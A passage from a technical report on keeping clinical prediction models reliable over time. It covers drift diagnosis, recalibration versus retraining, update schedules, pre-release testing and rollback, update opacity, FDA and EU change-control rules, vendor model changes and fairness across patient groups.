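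Hardt also shows how to recover the original signal without a holdout set, using three successive versions of a model. In the heart example, the predictions of 50%, 30% and 38% change by −20 and then +8 points. Dividing the second change by the first gives β = −0.4, and 30% + 0.4 × 50% gives the untreated risk of 50%. The calculation assumes that untreated risk and doctors' responses stay the same between versions. Hospitals usually retrain because something has changed, and Hardt notes that the method then can't isolate the model's influence.

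*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much can be learned from data that a model's own predictions have altered. One example is an app whose developer has data only on existing users. In the worst case, those users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate until new people join. The team proves limits on this kind of error and finds a trade-off between changing outcomes and learning from them, although retraining on altered data can sometimes tighten those limits. Their real data come from job training, so the size of these effects in health care is unknown.

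*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a more practical remedy, which takes the earlier prediction into account when training the new model. It helped in some experiments, including some on breast cancer data, but the results depended heavily on the rule that turned predictions into decisions. A hospital that changed its alert threshold or treatment protocol would therefore have to check whether the remedy still worked.

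## Choosing between repair, recalibration, retraining and withdrawal

Retraining is one of several responses to an alarm, and it can make matters worse if the fault is in the data, as with the broken laboratory link. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, therefore tells teams to look for the precise cause of a decline before deciding how to change the model.

### Working out what went wrong

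It makes sense to start with the causes that staff can rule out fastest. A data engineer can compare the model's inputs with patients' charts in an afternoon, but confirming that the same inputs now correspond to a different risk can require labels collected over months.

| Possible cause | How to check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or late data feed | Compare inputs with charts from the same hour; count missing values | Repair the feed, and pause the alerts if the model relies on the missing input |
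| New test, device or coding rule | Ask the laboratory, suppliers and coding office; look for a jump on one date | Convert new values to the old scale, or correct the labels |
| Different patients | Compare ages, diagnoses and types of admission | Plan staffing for the new number of alerts; recalibrate only if the risks are wrong |
| Treatment prompted by the model | Find out who received treatment because of an alert | Correct the performance figures before judging the model |
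| Changed link between inputs and outcome | Check calibration and AUC on recent labels once the other causes are ruled out | Recalibrate, refit or replace the model |

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), the consensus of an expert group hosted by the British medicines and devices regulator, uses a different order. The group asks first whether performance has worsened, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the labels have. That order suits an alarm based on outcomes, but it leaves an easy check until last. If the cause is a new coding rule, like the one for sepsis in the US, the team could spend weeks looking for a clinical explanation.

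Rotalinti and colleagues say that working out how much each of several causes contributed to a decline remains unsolved. A hospital can make some progress by fixing one cause at a time on stored data, as Clalit's team did for its new LDH kit. Any miscalibration left after a correction needs another explanation.

### How much drift is enough to act on

The British group judges drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. A sudden, large change in a model used to diagnose patients or decide who is seen first may justify suspending the model at once. A slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and recalibration at the next planned maintenance. In one case the group cites, a software update to mammography equipment tripled the share of women whom an AI breast-screening system would have recalled for more tests, although the model itself had not changed. The remedy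 was to adjust the decision threshold for the new software version.

The size of drift can be measured by the fall in AUC, the rise in calibration error or the number of patients whose care would change. The number of patients is usually the most informative, because a large statistical change may not affect anyone's treatment if it occurs far from the decision threshold. Drift can also matter when every prediction is right, because an influx of sicker patients, as in the pandemic, gives staff more alerts to answer.

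The group gives no numerical limits because these depend on the model's purpose. It allows teams to revise their limits as the consequences of drift become clearer. Revising limits for future alarms is reasonable, but a team that relaxes a limit during an investigation can persuade itself not to act.

### The ladder of updates

If the data are sound but the predicted risks are still wrong, the team can choose from a series of updates, each changing more of the model than the last.

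**Intercept correction** shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(p′) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the old prediction and p′ the corrected one. Suppose a model gave 1,000 recent patients a risk of 10% each, and 60 of them (6%) had the event. Then:

a = logit(0.06) − logit(0.10) = −2.75 + 2.20 = −0.55

If the model predicts a 20% risk for a later patient, the correction lowers the log-odds from −1.39 to −1.94, which gives a corrected risk of 12.6%. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.57. Multiplying the risks themselves by 0.6 would give a similar answer here, but scaling risks upward this way can produce probabilities above 100%.

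With only sixty events, the 95% interval for *a* is about −0.82 to −0.29, so the later patient's corrected risk could plausibly be between 10% and 16%.

When predictions vary between patients, *a* has no simple formula, so software tries different values until the corrected risks add up to the number of events that occurred. If half the patients had a predicted risk of 2% and half 18%, the average would still be 10%, but *a* would be −0.59.

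The AUC stays the same because the correction keeps patients in the same order. But with an alert threshold of 20%, a patient now needs an uncorrected score of just over 30% to trigger an alert.

**Linear recalibration** also corrects the spread of the predictions:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Suppose 7% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the event, as do 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 40%. The model underestimates risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second, so shifting all predictions in the same direction can't correct both. Setting the slope b to 0.69 and the intercept a to −0.57 corrects both and leaves predictions near 14% almost unchanged. Patients stay in the same order of predicted risk as long as b is positive.

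**Flexible recalibration** replaces the straight line with a curve, for a model that is accurate at the extremes but wrong in the middle. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, warn that a flexible curve can overfit by following chance patterns in the recent data. They also require that the curve never slope downwards, because otherwise a patient with a higher original score than another could get a lower recalibrated one.

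Their own method keeps the straight line but gives more weight to patients whose risk is near the treatment threshold. They prove that, among all versions of a model that rank patients the same way, the one calibrated at the threshold does the most good, provided the threshold reflects the true benefits and harms of treatment. The fit is less precise because patients far from the threshold count for less. The method also assumes that the outcome data come from people who did not receive the treatment. A hospital that has been acting on the model's alerts will often lack such data.

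**Refitting** re-estimates the weight of every input. A **new model** goes further and may use other inputs or another type of algorithm.

In *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) updated Eurolung1, a European model of complications after lung surgery, using data from 1,085 patients in Beijing, 91 of whom had complications. They were adapting the model to a new place, but the same calculations apply to changes over time. Intercept correction changed the intercept from −2.47 to −3.12 and left the other coefficients unchanged. Linear recalibration multiplied those coefficients by about 1.34.

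Refitting changed the coefficients in less believable ways. The coefficient for chronic kidney disease rose from 0.15 to 1.54, so the disease multiplied the odds of complications by 4.7 instead of 1.2, although only five patients had it. Open-chest surgery went from raising the risk to lowering it, based on 25 operations. The AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, and even that gain may not be real, because the team reports no test on a separate group of patients.

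### Picking the smallest sufficient change

Statistical procedures can help a team avoid refitting when a smaller change would do. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) propose one for logistic regression models in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*. The analyst first tests whether a refitted model fits recent patients significantly better than the original. If not, the analyst keeps the original. Otherwise, the analyst compares the refitted model with an intercept correction and then with linear recalibration, and stops at the first one that fits about as well.

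*Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019) extends the idea to other kinds of model. The procedure draws many random samples from recent patients, fits every candidate update to each sample, and scores the predictions for the patients left out of that sample. It then picks the simplest update whose accuracy is not reliably worse than that of the best. In simulations, it generally chose an intercept correction when only the outcome rate had changed and a refit when the links between inputs and outcome had changed. With small samples of records from US veterans' hospitals, it chose simpler updates than later results would have favoured. A "no update" result based on a few dozen events is therefore weak evidence that the model is sound.

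There is good evidence for preferring small changes when labels are scarce. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from a 2015 survey of US students and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but it overestimated risk in three of the four. They then updated the score using samples of different sizes, repeating the update 50 times at each size.

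With 250 students, of whom about 19 to 27 reported an attempt, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and intercept correction did better in every repetition. With 1,000 students, intercept correction met a preset calibration target in 76% to 88% of repetitions, compared with 22% to 70% for refitting. Shifting the intercept was the right repair for this kind of drift because the calibration slope had stayed close to 1 throughout. The result would not carry over to a model whose inputs had lost their meaning. The score identifies students who recall an attempt in the past year and does not predict future attempts.

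Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) reached a similar result with more updates in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*. They updated a model of one-year mortality after US lung transplants every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each refit had to estimate 15 parameters from about 60 deaths per quarter. Refitting on the latest quarter alone reduced the AUC to 0.57, compared with 0.60 for the unchanged model. Intercept correction gave an AUC of 0.61 and improved calibration.

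The simulation favoured frequent updating because it corrected the model with one quarter's patients and applied it to the next quarter's. In a real programme, nobody would yet know whether the earlier patients had survived the year, so the correction would have to use patients from at least a year earlier.

### How often to update

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten retraining schedules on 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. The model estimates each child's chance of admission on arrival, and the sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The team used the first year of records only for training, then worked through five years of records as if the model were live.

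| Retraining | AUC | Average error in beds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted risks, was 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without retraining. Predicting the average risk of 20% for every child would give a score of about 0.16. The calibration intercept was 0.034 with weekly retraining and 0.321 without, so the unchanged model predicted too few admissions. By 2024 the unchanged model was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, in a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department.

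Less frequent retraining did not always increase the error. Retraining every six months did slightly better than every three, and every two years slightly better than every year. This may be because some retraining dates fell soon after the large shift of early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia. The team calls monthly retraining non-inferior to weekly, but they tested only for a difference and set no margin for an acceptable loss. They also did not try recalibration. Since the unchanged model's error was mostly in one direction, a monthly intercept correction might have given much of the same benefit.

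Monthly retraining was feasible because the hospital knows within hours whether it has admitted a child, and each retraining took about five minutes on powerful computers. For a model that predicts one-year mortality, it can take a year to learn a patient's outcome, so recent labels are not available for frequent retraining.

At a general hospital in the same city, retraining every three months had no clear advantage over retraining every six. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on visits from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on 455,496 later visits. The average error was 7.4 beds a day without retraining, 4.5 with retraining every three months and 4.0 with retraining every six.

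Some models need no update for years. *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections* reports much the same results in 2023 whether researchers left the models alone, retrained them or updated them with the latest year's data. Resistance rates had been fairly stable. An unnecessary update can slightly worsen calibration. When the event rate stayed constant in the simulations in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models were less well calibrated than the one left alone, because each update added some chance error.

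Updating only when monitoring detects a problem avoids much of this. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on COVID-19 patients at 12 New York hospitals, where 28-day survival rose from 77% in the earlier patients to 89% in the later ones. After every 500 new patients, software checked the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded 3 percentage points. Over 25,677 patients, that gap was 11.9 points without updates. Correcting only the intercept, a single number, reduced it to 2.1 points, compared with 1.6 for linear recalibration and 1.4 for re-estimating the coefficients.

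A model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure needed even fewer changes. According to the summary of the study in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, six years of monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and the updated model was better calibrated than the original or one retrained every year. Updating after a detected shift also worked better than updating at fixed intervals in the Toronto hospitals, though the size of the gain is doubtful.

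A retraining trigger is useful only if its signal picks up the changes that matter. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) compared daily retraining with retraining triggered by changes in the distribution of the data. On financial and web-traffic data, triggered retraining performed almost as well as daily retraining with a small fraction of the updates. On heart-rhythm recordings it did much worse, probably because large differences between patients hid the relevant changes.

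These results support checking a model on a fixed schedule and changing it when a predefined trigger is met. The schedule should depend on how quickly new labels arrive, since a monthly check that adds five new events provides little new evidence about the model's performance.

### Recent patients or all patients

Anyone refitting a model must also choose how far back the training data should go. Recent records reflect current care but contain fewer events. In the lung transplant study, adding seven older quarters of data to the latest one raised the refitted model's AUC from 0.57 to 0.60, while the recalibrated models hardly changed.

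Retraining on every record, by contrast, can make a model slow to reflect recent changes. The general hospital in Perth retrained on all its earlier data, so by the end of 2022 the latest quarter made up less than 4% of the records. Its bed forecasts got worse over the years despite the retraining, and Williams's team suggests that large recent shifts may have carried too little weight. A reasonable compromise is to estimate the model's many coefficients from several years of data and then set the intercept using the last few months. Records from before a change of test or coding system need converting first, and records from a period when a data feed was broken are better left out.

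Neural networks are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, as the Toronto team found. A network uses the same weights for all patients, so further training on new records alone adjusts those weights to suit the new records and can make the network less accurate for patients missing from them. For example, a network updated only on summer admissions may do worse on winter pneumonia. Developers can limit this by mixing older cases into the new data, keeping some layers fixed or penalising large changes to the weights. They can check whether these precautions worked by testing the network on a permanent set of older and rare cases.

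Research on updating such models has mostly aimed to adapt general models to new tasks rather than maintain models already in use. Meijerink and colleagues reviewed 78 articles in *Updating methods for artificial intelligence–based clinical prediction models* (2025), excluding methods for regression models. About 94% of the articles concerned neural networks and 65% used medical images. In the most common method, researchers kept the first layers of an existing network, added new ones and trained the whole network again. Just over half the articles adapted a general model to a specialised clinical task, so it didn't matter if the network became worse at its original task. A hospital maintaining a model still has to treat the kinds of patients in the original training data, so methods that work well for adaptation may be unsafe for maintenance.

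### Acting before the alarm

Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, sort maintenance into four approaches according to when people act.

- **Preventive** work happens during design, when developers choose inputs whose meaning is likely to stay stable. The German team that left out laboratory tests ordered only for high-risk patients was doing this. Models that learn continuously also belong here, although they need close supervision.
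- **Preemptive** work deals with announced changes. A team that hears of a new test kit or coding system can convert the inputs before the switch.
- **Responsive** work uses monitoring data to trigger an update, as in the New York hospitals. It can catch changes that nobody announced, but only after some patients have received wrong predictions.
- **Reactive** work begins when a user complains, as the nurses in Michigan did about sepsis alerts.

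Hospitals have long relied on user complaints by default, according to Davis and colleagues, who would keep complaints as a last resort because users who have seen a model fail may stop trusting it. Complaints can still reveal problems that performance figures don't show, such as an accurate alert that arrives after the doctor has already decided.

Preemptive work requires people who know which models use which inputs, and a small hospital may have nobody in that job. Responsive work requires a record of the model's initial calibration. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that developers had assessed calibration for only 32% of 56 models in clinical use.

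### Pausing and retiring a model

A pause is justified when wrong predictions are more dangerous than none, for example when a key input has stopped arriving and the missing values lower the predicted risk. Staff then need a fallback, such as the routine observations they used before. If the software keeps computing predictions without showing them, the team can also collect outcomes that the alerts have not influenced, which it needs for a sound update. A hospital can also switch a model off only on the wards where it fails.

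Published guidance says little about when to withdraw a model for good. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* asks agencies to decide in advance what would trigger retraining or suspension and to plan for retirement, but leaves the limits to them. Net benefit, the measure that Mishra's team uses, offers one test. For a threshold R, it is:

net benefit = true alerts − false alerts × R / (1 − R)

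The sepsis example at the start of the report used a threshold of 20%, so each false alert did a quarter as much harm as a true alert did good. In the year of release, 60 true and 140 false alerts gave a net benefit of 60 − 35 = 25 for every 1,000 patients. Five years later, 30 true and 170 false alerts gave 30 − 42.5 = −12.5, so the hospital would have been better off without the alerts.

Recalibration would correct the risks in that example, but the highest predicted risk would then be 15%, below the 20% threshold, so the model would never raise an alert and its net benefit would be zero. Refitting might help if some combination of inputs still identified patients with a risk above 20%. If no combination did, the hospital would have no reason to keep the model for this purpose, even if its AUC were high.

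Teams have reason to pause a model if its net benefit is negative before repair, and to retire it if its net benefit is zero or less after the best available update. To calculate net benefit, they need to correct outcomes for treatment prompted by the alerts and have enough events that chance could not easily explain the result. They also need to check the result in separate groups of patients, since they usually maintain one model for everyone.

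Other reasons for withdrawal need no calculation. The hospital may have stopped collecting one of the model's inputs, or a new guideline may recommend the same treatment for every patient, whatever their score. It is also hard to justify keeping a model when nobody records the outcomes it predicts, because its users could not tell whether it had begun to fail. Before switching off a model, the hospital has to find out which other systems use its scores and tell the staff who rely on it, because some of them may have stopped making the checks it replaced.

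## Testing and releasing an updated model

After recalibrating or retraining a model, a team must decide whether the new version is safe to release. Average performance is not enough to decide this, because a new version can be as accurate as the old one and still give many patients different results.

For example, two versions of a model classify the same 1,000 patients as high or low risk, and each is right about 900. If the new version corrects 50 of the old one's mistakes but makes 50 new ones, 100 patients get a different result, although accuracy is still 90%. If the two versions share no mistakes, they disagree about 200 patients.

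This can happen because many different models may fit the same records about equally well, which is known as model multiplicity. Incidental details of training help determine which one a team gets. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that changing only the order of the training records can produce a substantially different model. Recalibration is safer in this respect. An intercept correction keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so only results near the threshold change, and they all change in the same direction.

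### Measuring how much an update changes

The prediction flip rate is the share of people whose result changes from one version to the next, which is 10% in the example. A team can calculate it without labels by running both versions on the same cases. A flip may be a correction or a new mistake, and once outcomes are known, the compatibility score helps distinguish them. This score is the share of the old version's correct results that the new version also gets right, here 850 out of 900, or 94%.

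Self-consistency measures how far one person's result depends on which records happened to be in the training data. The team draws many random samples from those records, trains a model on each sample, and checks how often two of the models agree about that person. If a share q of the models classify the person as high risk, then:

self-consistency = q² + (1 − q)²

Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. A split of 85% to 15% gives about 0.75. A team can calculate it before an update to identify the patients whose results are most likely to change.

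### Four ways to update a diabetes model

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, measured these effects in a model for young people with type 1 diabetes. The model used glucose sensor data to classify weeks as high or low risk. A high-risk week had more than three episodes in which glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours. The data came from four US datasets, with 496 participants under 20 and about 11,300 weekly observations.

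The team split each dataset into six batches by date, with each participant in only one batch, and compared four strategies. The first retrained the model on all earlier batches, the second used only the latest batch, the third used a random sample of earlier data about the size of one batch, and the fourth left the first model unchanged. The team tested each version on the next batch, as in real use, and on a fixed 10% of participants excluded from training.

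The table shows the average results. A sensitivity gap is the absolute difference in sensitivity between two groups, such as girls and boys. Lower self-consistency means greater arbitrariness.

| Retraining | AUC | Gap by sex | Gap by age | Gap by caregiver's education | Gap by family income | Arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.11 |
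| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Random sample | 0.64–0.65 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| All earlier data | 0.64–0.65 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Retraining on the latest batch alone barely improved AUC. The random sample was about the same size but did as well as the full data, so the problem with the latest batch was probably its narrow range of patients, not its size. Full retraining gave the most stable predictions.

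The results for fairness are less clear than Bilionis and colleagues suggest. They write that retraining on the latest batch "consistently amplified" differences between groups. Compared with full retraining, their table supports this for sensitivity by age, education and income. But by sex, the latest-batch strategy had the smallest sensitivity gap of the four strategies (0.13, compared with 0.16 for full retraining), and its AUC gap was slightly smaller than that of full retraining (0.07 compared with 0.08). Batches averaged only about 17 to 30 participants, and chance alone pushes an absolute difference above zero, so gaps that differ by a few hundredths are weak evidence either way.

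Each update flipped 0% to 7% of predictions, but models that performed almost equally well at the same stage of retraining disagreed on roughly 20% to 32%. A low flip rate therefore doesn't mean that the data firmly support each person's result.

The team counted participants as unstable if more than 20% of their predictions flipped. This applied to 5.2% of girls and 4.2% of boys, a difference of two or three people if half the participants were girls. Self-consistency also fell below 0.75 at some stage for more of the girls (12.9%) than the boys (9.7%). Instability was more common among participants from lower-income families (5.4%) than those from higher-income families (3.6%), and among older children and those whose caregivers had less education. These differences are worth checking in larger studies, but the numbers here are too small to establish a pattern.

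Bilionis and colleagues also let the model abstain on unfamiliar cases and leave them to a clinician. The software measured each case's average distance to the most similar training examples and withheld predictions for the cases with the largest distances, up to a limit such as 5% of cases. In several datasets, flips were more common among these patients than among the rest, which suggests that the method found many of the unreliable predictions.

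Abstention usually improved performance on the remaining cases, but not for every group. In one dataset it slightly raised the AUC and narrowed the gaps by income. In another, it hardly changed the AUC and widened the sensitivity gap by age. Participants from lower-income families were also more likely to lose over a tenth of their weekly predictions (8.4%, compared with 5.3% of those from higher-income families). The text says this happened more often to boys too, but the table gives 6.8% for girls and 5.9% for boys. A clinic that uses abstention would need to count the people who go without predictions and make sure somebody reviews their cases.

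### Tests before release

A new version needs testing on at least two sets of patients, both kept out of its training. A recent set shows whether the update works for current patients, and a fixed set that includes older and rarer cases shows whether the model now fails on cases the previous version handled.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, show why testing an updated model only on recent data is not enough. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then updated each with 5,000 images from another. On average, the AUC rose by 0.075 at the new hospital but fell by 0.176 at the original one. In the worst case, it fell from 0.878 to 0.610 at the original hospital. The updates used only images from the new hospital, so mixing in older ones would probably have reduced the loss.

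The team should also compare the new version with earlier versions, not just the last one. If it accepts a loss of up to 0.01 in AUC at each update, five updates can lower the AUC by 0.05 without any of them failing the test. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore asks developers to compare each new version with both the last version and the original. It also asks them to set acceptance criteria in advance and explain how they will prevent repeated use of the same test data from influencing development. To help prevent this, the team can reserve part of the fixed set for the final test and replace that part from time to time.

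The comparison needs to report sensitivity, calibration and flip rate separately for each important group of patients. The flip rate is especially useful for small groups because it can be measured even when too few patients have deteriorated to measure sensitivity. If 3% of all patients flip but 12% of those with kidney disease do, clinicians can, before release, review the kidney disease cases that flipped.

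### Silent running, staged release and rollback

Because stored records differ from what a live model receives, the next step is to run the new version alongside the old one on current patients, while showing staff only the old version's output. This reveals missing inputs, slow calculations and changes in the number of alerts. If the two versions classified 3% of patients differently in a hospital with 2,000 admissions a month, there would be 60 disagreements a month, few enough for clinicians to review them all.

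Outcomes from silent running can make the new version look better than it is. Suppose each version raises 40 alerts that the other does not, and 14 of the 40 patients in each set would deteriorate without treatment. Staff see only the old version's alerts and prevent half of those 14 deteriorations. The records then show seven deteriorations after the old version's alerts and 14 after the new version's, so the new version appears twice as accurate although the two are equally good. The corrections for treatment described earlier apply here too.

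If silent running reveals no serious fault, the hospital can release the new version on one ward and then extend it to others. A staged release limits the number of patients exposed to a fault and lets the hospital see how staff respond to the alerts. It is a poor test of accuracy, since a single ward could take more than a year to collect enough events to detect even a large fall in sensitivity. Staff who move between wards will also use both versions during the release, so the screen should show which one is running.

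Before releasing an update, the team decides what would make it return to the old version and who can order the return, and it practises the switch. It needs to keep the old version's thresholds and data conversions as well as its parameters. Sometimes the team cannot return to the old version. For example, if the update was a response to a new blood test, the old version may process every result from that test incorrectly, so the safe fallback is to pause the model.

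A version log records what changed and why, the training data, the test results, the thresholds, the release date and who approved the release. Every stored prediction should include the version number of the model that made it. Otherwise a later analysis will mix predictions from different versions, and a change caused by the release may look like drift on a control chart.

Users need notice before an update takes effect. FDA asks developers to tell users about differences in performance or inputs and any known problems that the update fixes. A nurse may find it most useful to know the practical effect, for example that alerts will rise from 20 to 24 a day and that most of the extra alerts will concern patients with kidney disease.

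### Can clinicians follow the change?

Hatherley argues that such notices do not solve a deeper problem. Clinicians learn from experience when a model is reliable and when to overrule it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Hatherley calls the problem update opacity, meaning that even an expert who inspects the model cannot explain why the current version gives a different result from an earlier version for the same inputs.

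In Hatherley's example, a doctor enters the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis is not necessarily better, and the doctor cannot examine the reasons for the change. Hatherley cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced how well people and models performed together until the users had adjusted. Adjustment plausibly takes longer when nobody can explain the change, but Hatherley gives no measurements of this among clinicians.

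One objection is that this sets a double standard, since colleagues change their minds and medical guidelines change too. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about the change, that a model affects far more decisions, and that people tend to rely too readily on automated advice. The first reply is persuasive. The concern about scale is partly offset because a hospital can test a new model on thousands of stored cases before anyone uses it, which it cannot do with a colleague's new opinion.

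Another response is to show that the new version is more accurate and leave its reasoning unexplained. Hatherley answers that patients depend on the decisions clinicians make with the model, and those decisions can get worse even as the model improves. This is a good reason to test clinicians and the model together, for example by asking a few doctors to work through cases with the new version before release.

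The other remedies each have limits:

- **Explanations** from standard tools cover only one version at a time. A tool could instead explain why two versions differ, but researchers have done little work on this, and its explanations might be convincing without being accurate.
- **Update cards** summarise changes in performance, training data and known weaknesses. Hatherley considers them too general to help with an individual patient and impractical for a model that changes every other day. Most of the health models described so far need updates monthly at most, so cards are feasible for them, and a few examples of flipped cases would make them more specific.
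- **High compatibility** between versions preserves what users have learned, but it can prevent some improvements. Measuring it also requires reliable labels, and doctors have no universally agreed definition of sepsis.

Until better methods exist, Hatherley often favours interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow. These largely remove the problem of update opacity for many risk scores. In a logistic regression, an analyst can calculate how much each input contributed to a patient's new score. A surgeon could therefore spot and question a doubtful change, such as the jump in the weight of kidney disease when researchers refitted the lung surgery model in Beijing. Update opacity is a more serious objection to retraining neural networks frequently.

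### Approval of changes in the United States

A company that sells a model as a medical device may also need permission to update it. In the United States, the company must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance, as part of the device's application. The company can then make those changes without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

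The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for three parts. The 2024 edition sets out the same three in detail:

- **A description of modifications** lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. It states whether each will be automatic or manual, whether it will be the same at every site, and how often the company expects to make it.
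- **A modification protocol** explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it against preset criteria, deliver the update and inform users. It also covers monitoring after release.
- **An impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, and considers the combined effect of all of them.

A plan can cover retraining on new data of the same kind or adapting the model to individual hospitals. The collapsed-lung results show why adapting to each hospital matters, since an update that helped one hospital harmed another. The device must keep its intended use, so a company could not use a plan to turn a sepsis model into a cancer test. If a new version fails the preset criteria and the company can't resolve the failure, it must record the failure and withhold the update.

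The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan may need a new application and can face legal action. A plan does not oblige the company to make any of the changes it describes, so a model with an approved plan for retraining may never be retrained.

Retraining was rare before such plans became common. Wu and colleagues examined 416 AI devices with FDA authorisations up to July 2023. Of these, 101 had at least one documented update, but only six had documented retraining on new data. The most common change, in 55 devices, was an added prediction task. Another 22 devices had unspecified changes to the model. Even if all 22 were retrained, the total would be 28, or less than 7% of the 416 devices.

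Bilionis and colleagues still relied on this count in April 2026. Repeating the count would now be harder, because companies can make changes under an authorised plan without a new application, and a count of applications would not include those changes. Researchers would have to check companies' version histories or product labels instead.

### Pre-planned changes in the European Union

Two European laws apply to these changes. Under the Medical Device Regulation, an independent organisation called a notified body checks and certifies most higher-risk devices before sale. The manufacturer of a certified device needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect safety or performance.

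Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in that assessment do not count as substantial.

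Under both the US and EU approaches, companies benefit from anticipating changes. A developer can plan for regular recalibration or a new scanner, but an unforeseen change in disease or treatment may still require a new review, perhaps when the update is most urgent. The regulations also do not define when to trigger an update or who should detect that a model has become unreliable, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024).

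Other countries may also adopt change control plans. An international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for authorities that want to do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### When a vendor changes the underlying model

Some developers build on a model that another company controls. For example, a wellbeing app might use a general language model to classify users' moods from their messages. If the vendor changes that model, the app's classifications may change even if the app's developer has changed nothing.

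This concern is based on how such services work, not yet on a documented failure of a health classifier. The United States is at an early stage of regulating such products. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 seeking views on how to regulate these devices. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that current quality rules call for new checks when a manufacturer changes a design, but a generative model's performance may drift without such a change. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own.

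The discussion paper also proposes confidential files in which vendors could give FDA information about their models (Morrison Foerster, *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI*, 2026). Vendors would submit these files voluntarily. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a file would not authorise a model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

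A developer can reduce the risk by using a fixed version of the vendor's model, if one is available, and by signing a contract that requires the vendor to give notice of changes to the model. It can also send the same few hundred test cases to the model every day and calculate the flip rate, which is the share of results that change. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the developer first has to measure the flip rate between repeated runs of one version. A sudden rise above that level suggests that the vendor has changed something, and the developer can then test the new behaviour before relying on it.

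## Keeping performance fair across groups over time

A model's overall performance can stay steady through years of monitoring and updates while its predictions get worse for one group of patients. A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in a chosen performance measure, and fairness drift is a change in that gap over time. The choice of measure matters because a model can look fair by one and unfair by another.

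### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose a hospital uses one model for 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients, and the software sends an alert when the predicted risk is 20% or more. The model predicts only two risks, 10% and 30%, and both are exactly right in each group. More of the older patients have a 30% risk.

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 10% risk (no alert) | 800 | 500 |
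| Patients with a 30% risk (alert) | 200 | 500 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 140 | 200 |
| Observed divided by expected events | 1 | 1 |
| Positive rate (share with an alert) | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 75% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 44% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 25 | 62.5 |

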